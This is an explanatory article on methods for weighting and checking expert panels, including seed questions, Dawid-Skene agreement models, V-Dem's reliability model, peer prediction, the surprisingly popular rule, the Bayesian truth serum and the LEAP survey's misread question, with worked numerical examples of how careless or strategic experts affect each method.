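Experts who work remotely can look up the answers to seed questions, and Hemming and colleagues mention a study in which some discovered where the data came from. An expert who enters the exact answer as the median every time gets a calibration score of only about 0.001 on ten seeds, because all the true values count as falling in the same interval. A cheat who instead puts half the medians just above the truth and half just below scores 0.55 with extremely narrow ranges, and probably gets most of the weight on the panel. Seeds about future events prevent this, since nobody can look up the answers. Gold questions with fixed answers also stop working once contributors share them with each other.

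Seed scores can catch bad contributors who behave the same way throughout. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers added unreliable members to panels of AI language models. As the share of unreliable members rose, weighting members by their answers to seed questions generally held up better than majority voting or equal averaging. The difference was largest when the added members were biased or confidently wrong.

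A strategic expert, however, has good reason to answer the seeds honestly. In the Great Lakes study, the seeds were about 2006 and the real questions were about 2025 or an imaginary past, so the experts could easily have told them apart. A dishonest expert could have done their best on the seeds to earn a high weight and then biased their other answers. Performance weighting would have made the damage worse, because the top scorer in that study had 65% of the weight, whereas one expert out of nine has 11% under equal weighting. In the 13 studies where only one expert kept any weight, the whole result depended on that person's honesty.

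Organisers can make seed questions harder to recognise by asking them in the same form as the real questions and mixing the two. A panel on economic growth could ask about next quarter, next year and 2050 on the same page. But experts will know that the organisers can't check a forecast for 2050 any time soon, so an expert who wants to influence policy can answer accurately about next quarter and still lie about 2050.

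## Estimating reliability from agreement among experts

Some expert judgements, such as how freely a country's courts worked in 1950, can never be checked against a definite answer, but organisers can still compare the experts with each other. If experts make their mistakes independently, the good ones will tend to agree because they are all close to the truth, while careless ones will agree with others only by chance. Statistical models use these patterns to estimate the right answers and each expert's reliability at the same time.

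### Guess, score, reweight, repeat

Dawid and Skene published the classic procedure in 1979, for medical records in which clinicians disagree about the same patient. A simplified version for yes-or-no questions has four steps:

1. Guess the answer to each question by majority vote.
2. Count how often each expert matches the guessed answers.
3. Hold a new vote in which experts who matched more often have more weight.
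4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

An expert with accuracy *a* gets the weight

ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)).

If an expert is right 90% of the time, a yes from them multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by nine. Organisers can take the natural logarithm of this factor to get a weight for each expert, then add the evidence from several experts instead of multiplying it. An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of +2.20, 50% gives 0, and 20% gives −1.39.

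Suppose five experts answer ten questions. Anna and Ben match the majority on nine, and the other three match it on six each. On the last question Anna and Ben say no and the other three say yes, so the first guess is yes. In the weighted vote, Anna and Ben have 2.20 each, or 4.39 together before rounding, and the other three have 0.41 each, or 1.22 together. The answer changes to no, with a probability of about 96%. Anna and Ben now match all ten answers and the other three match only five, which is what they would get by tossing a coin. (A perfect record would give an infinite weight, so in practice analysts add a few imaginary mistakes to everyone's record.)

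The full procedure works with probabilities instead of fixed answers. It also estimates separate error rates for each true answer, because a doctor may miss many cases of a disease but rarely diagnose a healthy patient with it.

The negative weight means that an expert who is right only 20% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, as long as the organisers reverse the answers. Such a person could be a saboteur, or an honest expert who misread which end of the scale meant yes. Someone who answers at random provides no useful information, even if the answers are reversed.

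Accuracy can be misleading when most of the answers are the same. If only 5% of the events in a survey happen, someone who says no to everything is right 95% of the time without reading a question. Raykar and Yu's spammer score avoids this problem by using both error rates. If an expert says yes to a share *h* of the events that happen and no to a share *g* of those that don't, the score is

(*h* + *g* − 1)².

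The person who always says no has *h* = 0 and *g* = 1, for a score of 0. An expert who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of event scores 0.36, and so does one who is right 20% of the time on both. A low score therefore means that a person's answers carry little or no information, whatever their motives.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem odd that organisers can work out who is right without knowing any answers. The arithmetic needs at least three experts. Suppose each expert is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and they make mistakes independently. If *s* = 2*a* − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1, two experts will agree with probability

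½(1 + *s*₁*s*₂).

Suppose the first and second experts agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products *s*₁*s*₂, *s*₁*s*₃ and *s*₂*s*₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *s*₁² = 0.64, so *s*₁ is 0.8 and the first expert is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second expert and 70% for the third.

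However, *s*₁ could also be −0.8. The agreement rates would be identical if the experts were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time and every true answer were reversed. Starting from the majority vote steers the procedure towards the first solution, which amounts to assuming most experts are better than chance. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves more generally that, in a panel of language models with at least three informative members and independent errors, the pattern of agreement is enough to work out every member's reliability, including that of members who are only guessing.

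These results assume that organisers know the agreement rates exactly. With ten questions, each rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between 74% and 62%. Reliability estimates from a short survey are therefore very rough.

### V-Dem's model

V-Dem has the same problem on a much larger scale. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of country experts at over 4,200, but only about five rate each country and year. One question asks how free people are from political killings, from 0 (the state kills opponents systematically) to 4 (no such killings). Governments hide these killings, so experts may have different information. They may also understand the categories differently, so that, in the paper's words, "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'"

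The model assumes that each country has a true value *z* on a continuous scale, which an expert perceives with some random error:

perceived value = *z* + error.

The typical size of an expert's error is σ. The expert uses personal thresholds to turn the perceived value into a rating. Suppose Mary and Bob both perceive a value of 0.6 for the same country. If Mary's threshold for "mostly respected" is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.4, she will answer "somewhat" and he will answer "mostly". The model estimates each expert's thresholds so that it does not count such differences as unreliability.

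The reliability parameter is β = 1/σ. If *F* is the cumulative normal distribution and *t*ₖ is the expert's upper threshold for category *k*, the chance that the expert chooses that category is

*F*(β(*t*ₖ − *z*)) − *F*(β(*t*ₖ₋₁ − *z*)).

Suppose a category runs from 0 to 1 on an expert's scale, and the country's true value is 0.5. An expert with a reliability (β) of 2 chooses that category 68% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 chooses it only 20% of the time. V-Dem's final estimate is close to an average of what the experts perceived, with more weight on the more reliable experts.

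Pemstein and colleagues do not allow β to fall below zero, on the grounds that V-Dem's experts know "which direction is up". If a coder gave the worst countries the best ratings, Dawid and Skene's procedure could give that person a negative weight and use the answers as evidence. V-Dem's model can only lower β towards zero and treat the answers as noise, which limits the harm they can do but discards the information in them. Someone would have to look at the ratings to tell whether a coder with a low β is a saboteur reversing the scale or just isn't paying attention.

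Comparing thresholds is fairly easy within a country, because the experts rate the same years, but much harder across countries. If all five experts on one country are strict, they will agree with each other and the country will look worse than it is. V-Dem therefore asks experts to rate anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries. Since everyone reads the same description, differences in the ratings show who is strict and who is lenient. In some years, nearly 80% of returning experts have answered them.

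Bridge coders, experts who rate at least one extra country over a long period, also help to link the countries. V-Dem's methodology gives their number as 600 in one passage and 700 in another. Even so, Pemstein and colleagues say they don't have enough overlapping ratings to make countries fully comparable.

The model must also avoid counting one judgement many times. V-Dem's website lets experts drag a single rating across several decades. If five experts each gave Denmark a 4 for 60 years, treating every year separately would make them look extremely reliable. V-Dem treats any period in which no expert changed their rating as a single observation.

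With so few experts per country, the model's starting assumptions can strongly affect its estimates. When V-Dem tried a version that started every country at the world average, its estimate for the Netherlands fell in 2013–2014, the only period in which all the raters agreed there were no political killings. The current version starts from the average of the experts' own ratings, weighted by their stated confidence.

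### Which V-Dem experts are reliable

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Experts Reliable?*, compared β with V-Dem's information about its experts. They randomly chose six of V-Dem's 121 expert-rated questions, each answered by about 1,400 experts. A version of the study appeared in a journal in 2019.

Experts who varied their ratings more tended to be more reliable on all six questions, and Marquardt and colleagues interpret this variation as a sign of attention. More confident experts were more reliable on five of the six. V-Dem had also asked experts to score several well-known countries for democracy from 0 to 100. Those who put Sweden below 50 or North Korea above 50 were less reliable on four questions and slightly more reliable on two. This check resembles a bogus item, since almost any attentive expert should get it right.

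Most other characteristics made little difference. Age, type of employer and the number of countries an expert had rated showed no consistent pattern. These findings are fairly tentative, because about half of the experts had not completed the background questionnaire, and the differences were mostly small compared with the uncertainty in β.

Marquardt and colleagues say that reliability in this model means agreement with others, which isn't necessarily accuracy. They worried that if women, who are a minority of V-Dem's experts, saw a political system differently from men, the model could rate the women as less reliable even if their view was just as valid. They found small, inconsistent differences between men and women. That is reassuring about gender, but the model could still underrate a minority with better information, and V-Dem has no list of correct answers to check against.

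### How V-Dem handles problem coders

V-Dem keeps most unreliable experts in its data but gives their ratings less weight. *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate check for experts whose ratings look suspicious. After each annual update, an algorithm predicts every expert's new ratings from their past behaviour and the other experts' new ratings, then measures how far the actual ratings differ. Staff also look for experts who gave the same rating throughout when others saw change, who repeated a sequence of numbers, or whose scores suddenly jumped on many questions.

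The staff look closely at only the most extreme cases, which for sudden jumps are usually less than 1% of the 1,200 to 1,700 experts active in a given year. They start from a strong presumption that the expert is right, and look for events such as a coup that could explain the ratings. If they find nothing, they review whether the expert still meets the recruitment criteria. As a last resort, the project's leaders give the expert's ratings zero weight but archive the originals.

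V-Dem has removed fewer than a dozen of its more than 5,000 coders in ten years. Careless coding may be more common than this suggests, because V-Dem sets a very high bar for removal and relies on the model to handle milder cases.

The model also handles some strategic experts well. If someone rates every year one step too high but otherwise follows the same trends as everyone else, the model assigns them lenient thresholds and they do little damage. An expert who starts adding a step only when a favoured party takes power is harder to handle, because each expert has one set of thresholds for all years. A bias that most experts share, such as the excessive pessimism that V-Dem has tested for in an experiment, would look like agreement.

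### Scoring forecasters against each other

Peer prediction methods score people by comparing their answers with other people's. Economists and computer scientists developed these methods to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) point out in *Water from Two Rocks* that if people were paid simply for agreeing, two forecasters could earn the maximum by predicting success for every startup they were asked about.

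The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement one would expect anyway. The score is how often two people agree on the same question minus how often one person's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. Two people who always say yes agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero. If half of the true answers are yes and two independent experts are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of shared questions and match on 50% of different ones, for a score of 0.32. Someone who guesses has an expected score of zero with any partner.

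Surrogate scores try to estimate the Brier score that a forecaster would get if the outcomes were known. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use another person's answer as a stand-in for the outcome and correct for how often such answers are wrong. If the stand-in is wrong with probability *e* whether or not the event happens, the corrected score is

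((1 − *e*) × score if the stand-in is right − *e* × score if it is wrong) / (1 − 2*e*).

A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time (*e* = 0.2), the corrected score is −0.16 when the stand-in says yes and 0.84 when it says no. Neither is a possible Brier score for this forecast, but their expected value is correct. If the event happens, the stand-in says yes 80% of the time, and the expected score is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the expected score is 0.64. The closer *e* is to 0.5, the more the individual scores vary and the more questions organisers need.

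Organisers don't know the error rates, but Liu and Chen show how to estimate them from how often one person says yes to a question, how often two people both do, and how often three all do. Suppose these figures are 31%, 19.9% and 15.43%. They fit if 30% of the events happen and people say yes to 80% of those events and 10% of the others. They fit equally well if 70% of the events happen and people say yes to 10% of those events and 80% of the others. Organisers can choose between the two if they know whether most of the events will happen.

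Liu and Chen's scheme makes honesty the best policy for people who use the same strategy on every question, whatever the other participants do. They also prove that no scheme of this kind can guarantee this for people who choose a different strategy for each question. As with seed questions, a saboteur can therefore be honest most of the time and lie where it matters. Someone whose answers match the consensus on 95 questions out of 100 would have a weight of 2.94 in Dawid and Skene's procedure, including on the five questions where they lied.

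In Liu and Chen's tests, surrogate scores closely tracked the true Brier scores of over 1,000 people in a geopolitical forecasting competition. The estimated error rates were less accurate on some other data. On general-knowledge questions, people were wrong 49% of the time when one answer was true and 45% when the other was, so they did little better than guessing. The method estimated these rates at 35% and 31%.

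### Choosing a smaller crowd

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested whether peer scores can improve a group's forecasts. They used 14 data sets, seven from forecasting competitions and seven with questions on subjects such as state capitals and artwork prices. They ranked people by one of five peer scores, and for each question averaged the answers of the top 10% or the top ten people, whichever was more.

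The small groups were usually more accurate. Across the 14 data sets, a simple average of everyone had a Brier score of 0.145, while averages of the selected people scored between 0.111 and 0.115, an improvement of 21% to 24% (Wang and colleagues report doubled Brier scores, which are halved here). Selecting these people did not require any outcomes. The five peer scores gave similar results, and *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that earlier experiments had not shown clear differences between the methods either, so organisers can probably choose whichever is easiest to explain.

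When each of the five peer scores was used to select the top 30% of forecasters, about half of those selected were on all five lists. Of the forecasters on all five lists, 60% were among the most accurate 30%, twice the share expected by chance. The other 40% were not, so peer scores are more useful for choosing a group than for judging an individual.

Wang and colleagues also tested a method related to Dawid and Skene's that estimates the answers and people's reliability together. It was almost perfect on two sets of questions about state capitals. On four other data sets, it did worse than answering 50% to every question (they mention only three of these in their discussion). Its average score was 0.158, worse than that of the simple average. They suggest that its performance depends heavily on whether the data fit its assumptions. It also tends to give answers close to 0% or 100%, so its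 mistakes are penalized heavily.

### When the majority shares a mistake

All these methods rely on most experts being informative and on their mistakes being independent, but experts who have read the same papers are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

Suppose five experts answer ten yes-or-no questions. Three of them rely on an out-of-date report that gives the wrong answer to four questions. Each of the three also misses one question that the report got right, and no two of them miss the same one. The other two have newer data and answer everything correctly.

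| Experts | Correct answers | Answers matching the majority | Weight each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 who used the old report | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2.20 |
| 2 with newer data | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 |

On each of the four disputed questions, the three experts have a combined weight of 6.59, compared with 0.81 for the other two. The procedure therefore assigns the wrong answer a probability of 99.7%. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the weighted answers are the same as the original majority's. The three experts who deserve a weight of zero determine every answer, and the two best experts on the panel are rated little better than chance.

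In the example, the procedure overruled three people because the other two, Anna and Ben, kept agreeing with the consensus and with each other. It would have done the same if Anna and Ben had been copying from the same source, even though their agreement would then have been much weaker evidence of reliability. Experts who submit the same AI model's answers could likewise easily appear to be the most reliable people on a panel. A coordinated group can produce this kind of agreement on purpose, so organisers need other methods to limit the damage.

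Probability forecasts have the same weakness. One of the five scores that Wang and colleagues tested compares each forecast with an estimate of the true probability taken from the group. In the panel of twenty experts who answered a single question, the mean forecast was 12.5%. If organisers penalise each forecast by its squared difference from that mean, the careful majority who said 5% get 0.006, the saboteurs who said 0% get 0.016, and the informed pair who said 40% get 0.076. But if the true probability is 40%, the informed pair have the best expected Brier score on the panel and the saboteurs have the worst.

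Something similar seems to have happened with one set of art-price questions. Liu and Chen found that for artworks on one side of the price in the question, people's answers were wrong 67% of the time. Their method detected the problem, estimating the error rate at 59%. But when Wang and colleagues used peer scores to select people in the same data set, the Brier score rose from 0.24 to between 0.26 and 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. By contrast, in the forecasting competitions, where the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions, selection helped in most data sets.

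A few known answers can help a great deal. Suppose the organisers of the five-person panel learn the true answers to two of the four disputed questions and fix them in the model as seed questions. The three experts who used the old report now match seven answers out of ten, and the two with newer data match eight. Their combined weights are 2.54 and 2.77, so the informed pair narrowly win the vote on the other two disputed questions. In the next round the pair match all ten answers, and the other three match five. But this works only if the seed questions cover the subject on which the majority is wrong. Two seeds from the other six questions would have left every weight unchanged. Without seeds on the right subject, the organisers could read the experts' reasons and notice that three cite the same old report. They could also ask the experts to predict each other's answers, which sometimes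 reveals a minority that knows more.

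## Asking experts to predict each other's answers

People who know something that most of their colleagues don't can often foresee that they will be outvoted. Organisers can use this by asking each expert for an answer and for a meta-prediction, which is an estimate of the percentage of other experts who will give each answer. Careless contributors haven't thought about the question, so they have little basis for predicting others' answers.

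In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected most people to get it wrong. The two groups were about equally confident, so weighting answers by confidence would not have changed the result.

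### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 100 engineers judge whether a bridge has a hidden fault. Forty say yes and 60 say no. The engineers who say yes predict on average that 33% of the panel will say yes, and the others predict 29%, so the average prediction is about 31%. Since 40% said yes, the method chooses yes as the "surprisingly popular" answer, even though most of the panel said no.

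The rule works here because the engineers know how likely their colleagues are to notice warning signs. Suppose they all start out thinking a fault is as likely as not. They also know that 40% of engineers will notice signs if the bridge is faulty, and 20% will think they see some if it is sound. By Bayes' theorem, an engineer who notices signs should put the chance of a fault at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%, and say yes. One who notices nothing should put it at 43% and say no.

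Most of the panel will say no whether or not the bridge is faulty, so a majority vote can't show whether it is. The engineers don't know whether 40% or 20% of them will say yes, so they all predict something in between. If the bridge is faulty, the share who say yes is above the average prediction, and if it is sound, the share is below it, so the rule gives the right answer in both cases.

Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule can reliably identify the correct answer using only people's answers and their confidence. They compare simplified models of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The correct answer is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia.

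| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions differ between the two questions, so only they can show that the correct answers are different.

The proof assumes a very large panel of honest people who have independent evidence, reason by Bayes' theorem and know how the others would answer in each case. Real experts won't meet all these conditions, but the rule can still work when they make some mistakes. For example, it works if the engineers simply assume their own answer is correct and predict 40% or 20% accordingly.

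Careless contributors who predict an even split do little harm if they answer at random, but more if they all choose the same answer. Suppose the bridge is faulty, but 20 of the 100 engineers carelessly answer no and leave their prediction at 50%. Only 32% of the panel then answers yes, below the average prediction of 34%, so the rule wrongly chooses no.

The rule is also easier to sabotage than a majority vote. Suppose the bridge is sound, but ten of the 100 engineers want the authorities to close it. They say yes and predict that nobody else will. This raises the share who say yes to 28% and lowers the average prediction to under 27%, so yes wins. The saboteurs would need 38 people to win a majority vote.

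### Facts and forecasts

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgements. Students judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital, and workers on Mechanical Turk answered trivia questions. Dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students judged whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 judgements where people were also asked how confident they were, it made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence.

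The improvement was largest for state capitals, where the rule made 48% fewer errors than majority voting. On the trivia questions it made only 14% fewer. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. As a result, the rule could rarely overturn the majority on trivia. The workers may not have thought much about their predictions, or may have had no idea what other people knew about trivia.

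The surprisingly popular rule was well suited to art prices, on which peer prediction had failed. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Professionals all know that expensive artworks are rare, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

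The rule has been less successful with forecasts. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested it on sports results and the 2018 US elections. The table shows how many outcomes each method predicted correctly, counting ties as half. The last column is for FiveThirtyEight, a website that published statistical forecasts.

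| Outcomes | Forecasters | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 116.5 | 120 | 111 | 134 |
| | Top fifth on a football quiz | 127.5 | 129 | 130 | 134 |
| 110 elections | All Mechanical Turk workers | 87 | 87.5 | 88 | 95 |
| | Self-rated experts | 85 | 84 | 79 | 95 |
| | Perfect scorers on a politics quiz | 87.5 | 88 | 91 | 95 |
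| 465 basketball games | Fans and sport psychology students | 306.5 | 304.5 | 313 | 317 |

The surprisingly popular rule was the best way to combine forecasts from people who had shown they knew the subject, but it beat the other methods by only a few outcomes each time, which could easily be luck. It did worst with people who merely called themselves experts. Rutchick and colleagues also describe an earlier football study by Lee, Danileiko and Vi, in which the rule did worse than a simple majority even among self-rated experts.

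The rule probably works less well on forecasts because nobody knows the answer yet. Someone who has learned that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania has decisive evidence, whereas a fan who expects an upset may only have a hunch. Even under ideal conditions, the rule finds the answer that best fits the panel's evidence, which may be misleading.

### Paying for honest answers

Prelec had already used the same pair of questions in 2004 to design a payment for honesty, called the Bayesian truth serum. It is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score of a person who chooses answer *k* as

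ln(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ) + α Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ).

Here *x*ⱼ is the share of people who chose answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *p*ⱼ is this person's own prediction. The first term, the information score, is positive if the person's answer is more common than people predicted. The second term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The organisers choose α, which sets how much predictions count.

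Honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which means that people who expect everyone else to be honest expect to score best by being honest too. The table gives the information scores for the 100 engineers.

| Answer | Score if the bridge is faulty | Score if it is sound | Expected by an engineer who saw signs | Expected by one who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.27 | −0.39 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
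| No | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.06 | +0.01 |

An engineer who saw warning signs thinks there is a two in three chance of a fault, so the expected score for saying yes is ⅔ × 0.27 − ⅓ × 0.39 = 0.05. Saying no has an expected score of −0.06, so the engineer does better by saying yes, despite expecting most of the panel to say no. Engineers who saw nothing do better by saying no.

But honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If all the engineers agreed to swap yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, they would get the same scores as before. Anyone who then went back to telling the truth would expect a lower score. The scores therefore can't be used to tell an honest panel from one whose members all lie in the same way.

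As with proper scoring rules, the payment may not sway people who also want to influence the decision. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of political advisers.

### Does the truth serum change answers?

Frank and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to run some of the largest tests. In one, people flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. Without the truth serum, 43% of the flips reported by the 2,032 people in the control group were tails, instead of the expected 50%. The researchers told another 1,822 people that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would get a 50-cent bonus. This group reported 47% tails.

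This is a clear improvement, but the formula may have contributed little to it. If everyone reports honestly and predicts an even split, heads and tails both get an information score of zero, so the only remaining incentive is the extra cent for lying. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty may have been enough. In a similar experiment with dice, people reported more honestly with the truth serum than without it, but showing them the scores for each option did not significantly change the rolls they reported.

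Two later preregistered studies were less encouraging. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams asked 877 people about socially undesirable attitudes and behaviour. People paid according to the truth serum agreed with fewer of the undesirable statements than those paid normally, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen failed to replicate an earlier finding that the truth serum changed people's answers to rating scales.

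*Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* also reports weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes the answers people give about themselves. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking experts for their own answers first and not letting them change those answers later.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment methods for questions with no checkable answer and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them. Many are too complicated for contributors to work out how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive can't influence those answers much.

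### Picking out credible respondents

Radas and Prelec (2019), in *Whose data can we trust*, used meta-predictions to judge people rather than answers. They asked people whether they would buy a new product and what percentage of others would. Suppose 60% would buy it if it is good and 20% if it is bad. People who understand the product will know which figure to predict. Someone who can't tell whether it is good, and thinks both possibilities are equally likely, will predict 40%, which is wrong whether the product is good or bad.

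They calculated everyone's prediction score, the second term of the truth serum. A statistical model then sorted the scores into two overlapping groups and estimated each person's probability of belonging to the better one. The corrected estimate is

(sum of the probabilities of people who said they would buy) / (sum of everyone's probabilities).

Radas and Prelec tested this in three experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 166 people saw nine products at three prices each. For each product, one group said whether they would buy it, and the other decided whether to enter a lottery whose winner had to buy it. The correction reduced the average error only from 12 to 11 percentage points, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

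The other two experiments used real sales. People said whether they would buy each of three products, and later in the survey they had the chance to do so. The table shows averages across the products. The corrected figures are ranges because Radas and Prelec tried three versions of the statistical model.

| Experiment | People | Said they would buy | Corrected estimate | Actually bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
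| Second | 200 | 40% | 27–32% | 6% |
| Third | 500 | 44% | 35–37% | 4% |

The corrected estimates were significantly closer to actual sales but still far too high. In the third experiment, for example, 60% of people said they would buy a smart watch and 9% did, while the corrected estimates ranged from 57% to 64%. Having to write a cheque or give their address put some people off, but this explained only about eight percentage points of the gap.

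Nearly any method that lowered the estimates would have improved them. Halving the percentage who said they would buy each product would have reduced the average error to 14 points in the second experiment and 18 in the third, while Radas and Prelec's corrections left errors of 21 to 26 and 31 to 33 points, respectively. Radas and Prelec also had no direct evidence that the people they classed as credible were better informed or more attentive.

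### Knowing the subject and knowing the consensus

Someone can predict a panel's answers well without knowing much about the subject. A journalist who interviews economists every week may know what growth they expect without having an independent view. An expert with new data may predict the panel badly by assuming that others have seen the data too.

The earlier panel of twenty experts had a mean forecast of 12.5%. Suppose its two informed experts believe that half of the panel shares their information. They would predict a mean of 22.5%, halfway between their own 40% and the majority's 5%. A saboteur who expects everyone to say 5% would be closer to the actual mean, so organisers who judged credibility by these predictions would trust the saboteur more than the informed pair. A good meta-prediction shows some attention and familiarity with the field, but it doesn't show that the expert's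 own answer is honest.

The danger is greater when organisers reward people for giving the same answer as everyone else. Lehmann describes a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. An expert on a forecasting panel would have the same reason to hide specialist knowledge.

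Rewarding people for matching a better-informed group can still be useful. Lehmann describes a 2021 experiment in which 1,284 people made forecasts on ten questions. Those paid for predicting what superforecasters would say were significantly more accurate than those not paid for accuracy. This method could help with forecasts about 2050 or the risk of a global catastrophe, but it is a poor way to find an expert who knows something the superforecasters don't.

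### The LEAP question

Meta-predictions are also easy to confuse with ordinary forecasts, as happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For their November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%.

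The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the mistake, and a blogger called titotal explained it in detail. A footnote also wrongly described the figure as the probability that panellists would choose the rapid scenario. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, since a candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

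In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The table extends the example to the question LEAP actually asked by supposing that 90% or 20% of panellists would choose "rapid".

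| Where it appeared | What it referred to | This expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | The chance that progress will be rapid | 23% |
| Footnote | The chance that the panel will choose "rapid" | 36% |
| Survey | The percentage of panellists who will choose "rapid" | 36% |

Even the 36% for the survey question depends on the scoring. It is the best answer because LEAP penalised squared errors. If LEAP had penalised absolute errors, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two results.

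The difference also matters when inferring an expert's belief from the published figure of 23%. An expert with the same view of the panel who gave that answer to the survey question would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

The LEAP team corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But they defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The organisers therefore can't score a direct forecast objectively, but they can count how many panellists choose each scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the team, also argued that asking about the panel is useful when an expert will call progress rapid whatever happens, because the organisers can still reward that expert for correctly predicting what the others will say.

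titotal accepted that some questions should be possible to score but replied that a single number can't separate an expert's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it. Another person may give the same answer because they think the panellists will choose at random. titotal suggested asking experts for their own probabilities as well as their predictions about the panel. This seems the better design, since the organisers would still have answers they could score, and readers would learn what the experts believe.

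Karger also said that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. But the mistake affected one of only a few questions about AI progress in general, and the one many readers would care about most.

Some panellists probably misread the question too. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread it. Nobody knows how many others did, so even the corrected figure is hard to interpret.

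An odd answer may reveal a problem with the question rather than with the expert. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of panellists will choose "rapid progress", and an expert misreads the question and enters 2%, their own probability of rapid progress. If many panellists choose "rapid progress", the expert will get a poor prediction score and may look careless, even though 2% was an honest and considered forecast of progress. The survey could catch this mistake by asking the expert to confirm that they meant 2 out of every 100 panellists.

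## Finding experts whose answers serve their interests

Strategic experts may skew their answers to win a prize, build a reputation for bold or safe judgement, profit from the outcome or change policy. They can still answer attentively and coherently, so most of the checks described so far will miss them.

Stock analysts are a well-documented case. According to the review *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013), an optimistic forecast about a company can win business for the analyst's bank, raise trading commissions and keep the company willing to talk to the analyst. Analysts with a history of optimism have also had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues.

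### How contests reward exaggeration

Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has an 80% chance of happening. If organisers paid each of them by a proper scoring rule, both would report 80%. But suppose only the forecaster with the better score wins a prize, and a coin toss settles ties. If both report 80%, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 81% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, and so has an 80% chance of winning. The exaggeration barely reduces accuracy, raising the expected Brier score only from 0.16 to 0.1601.

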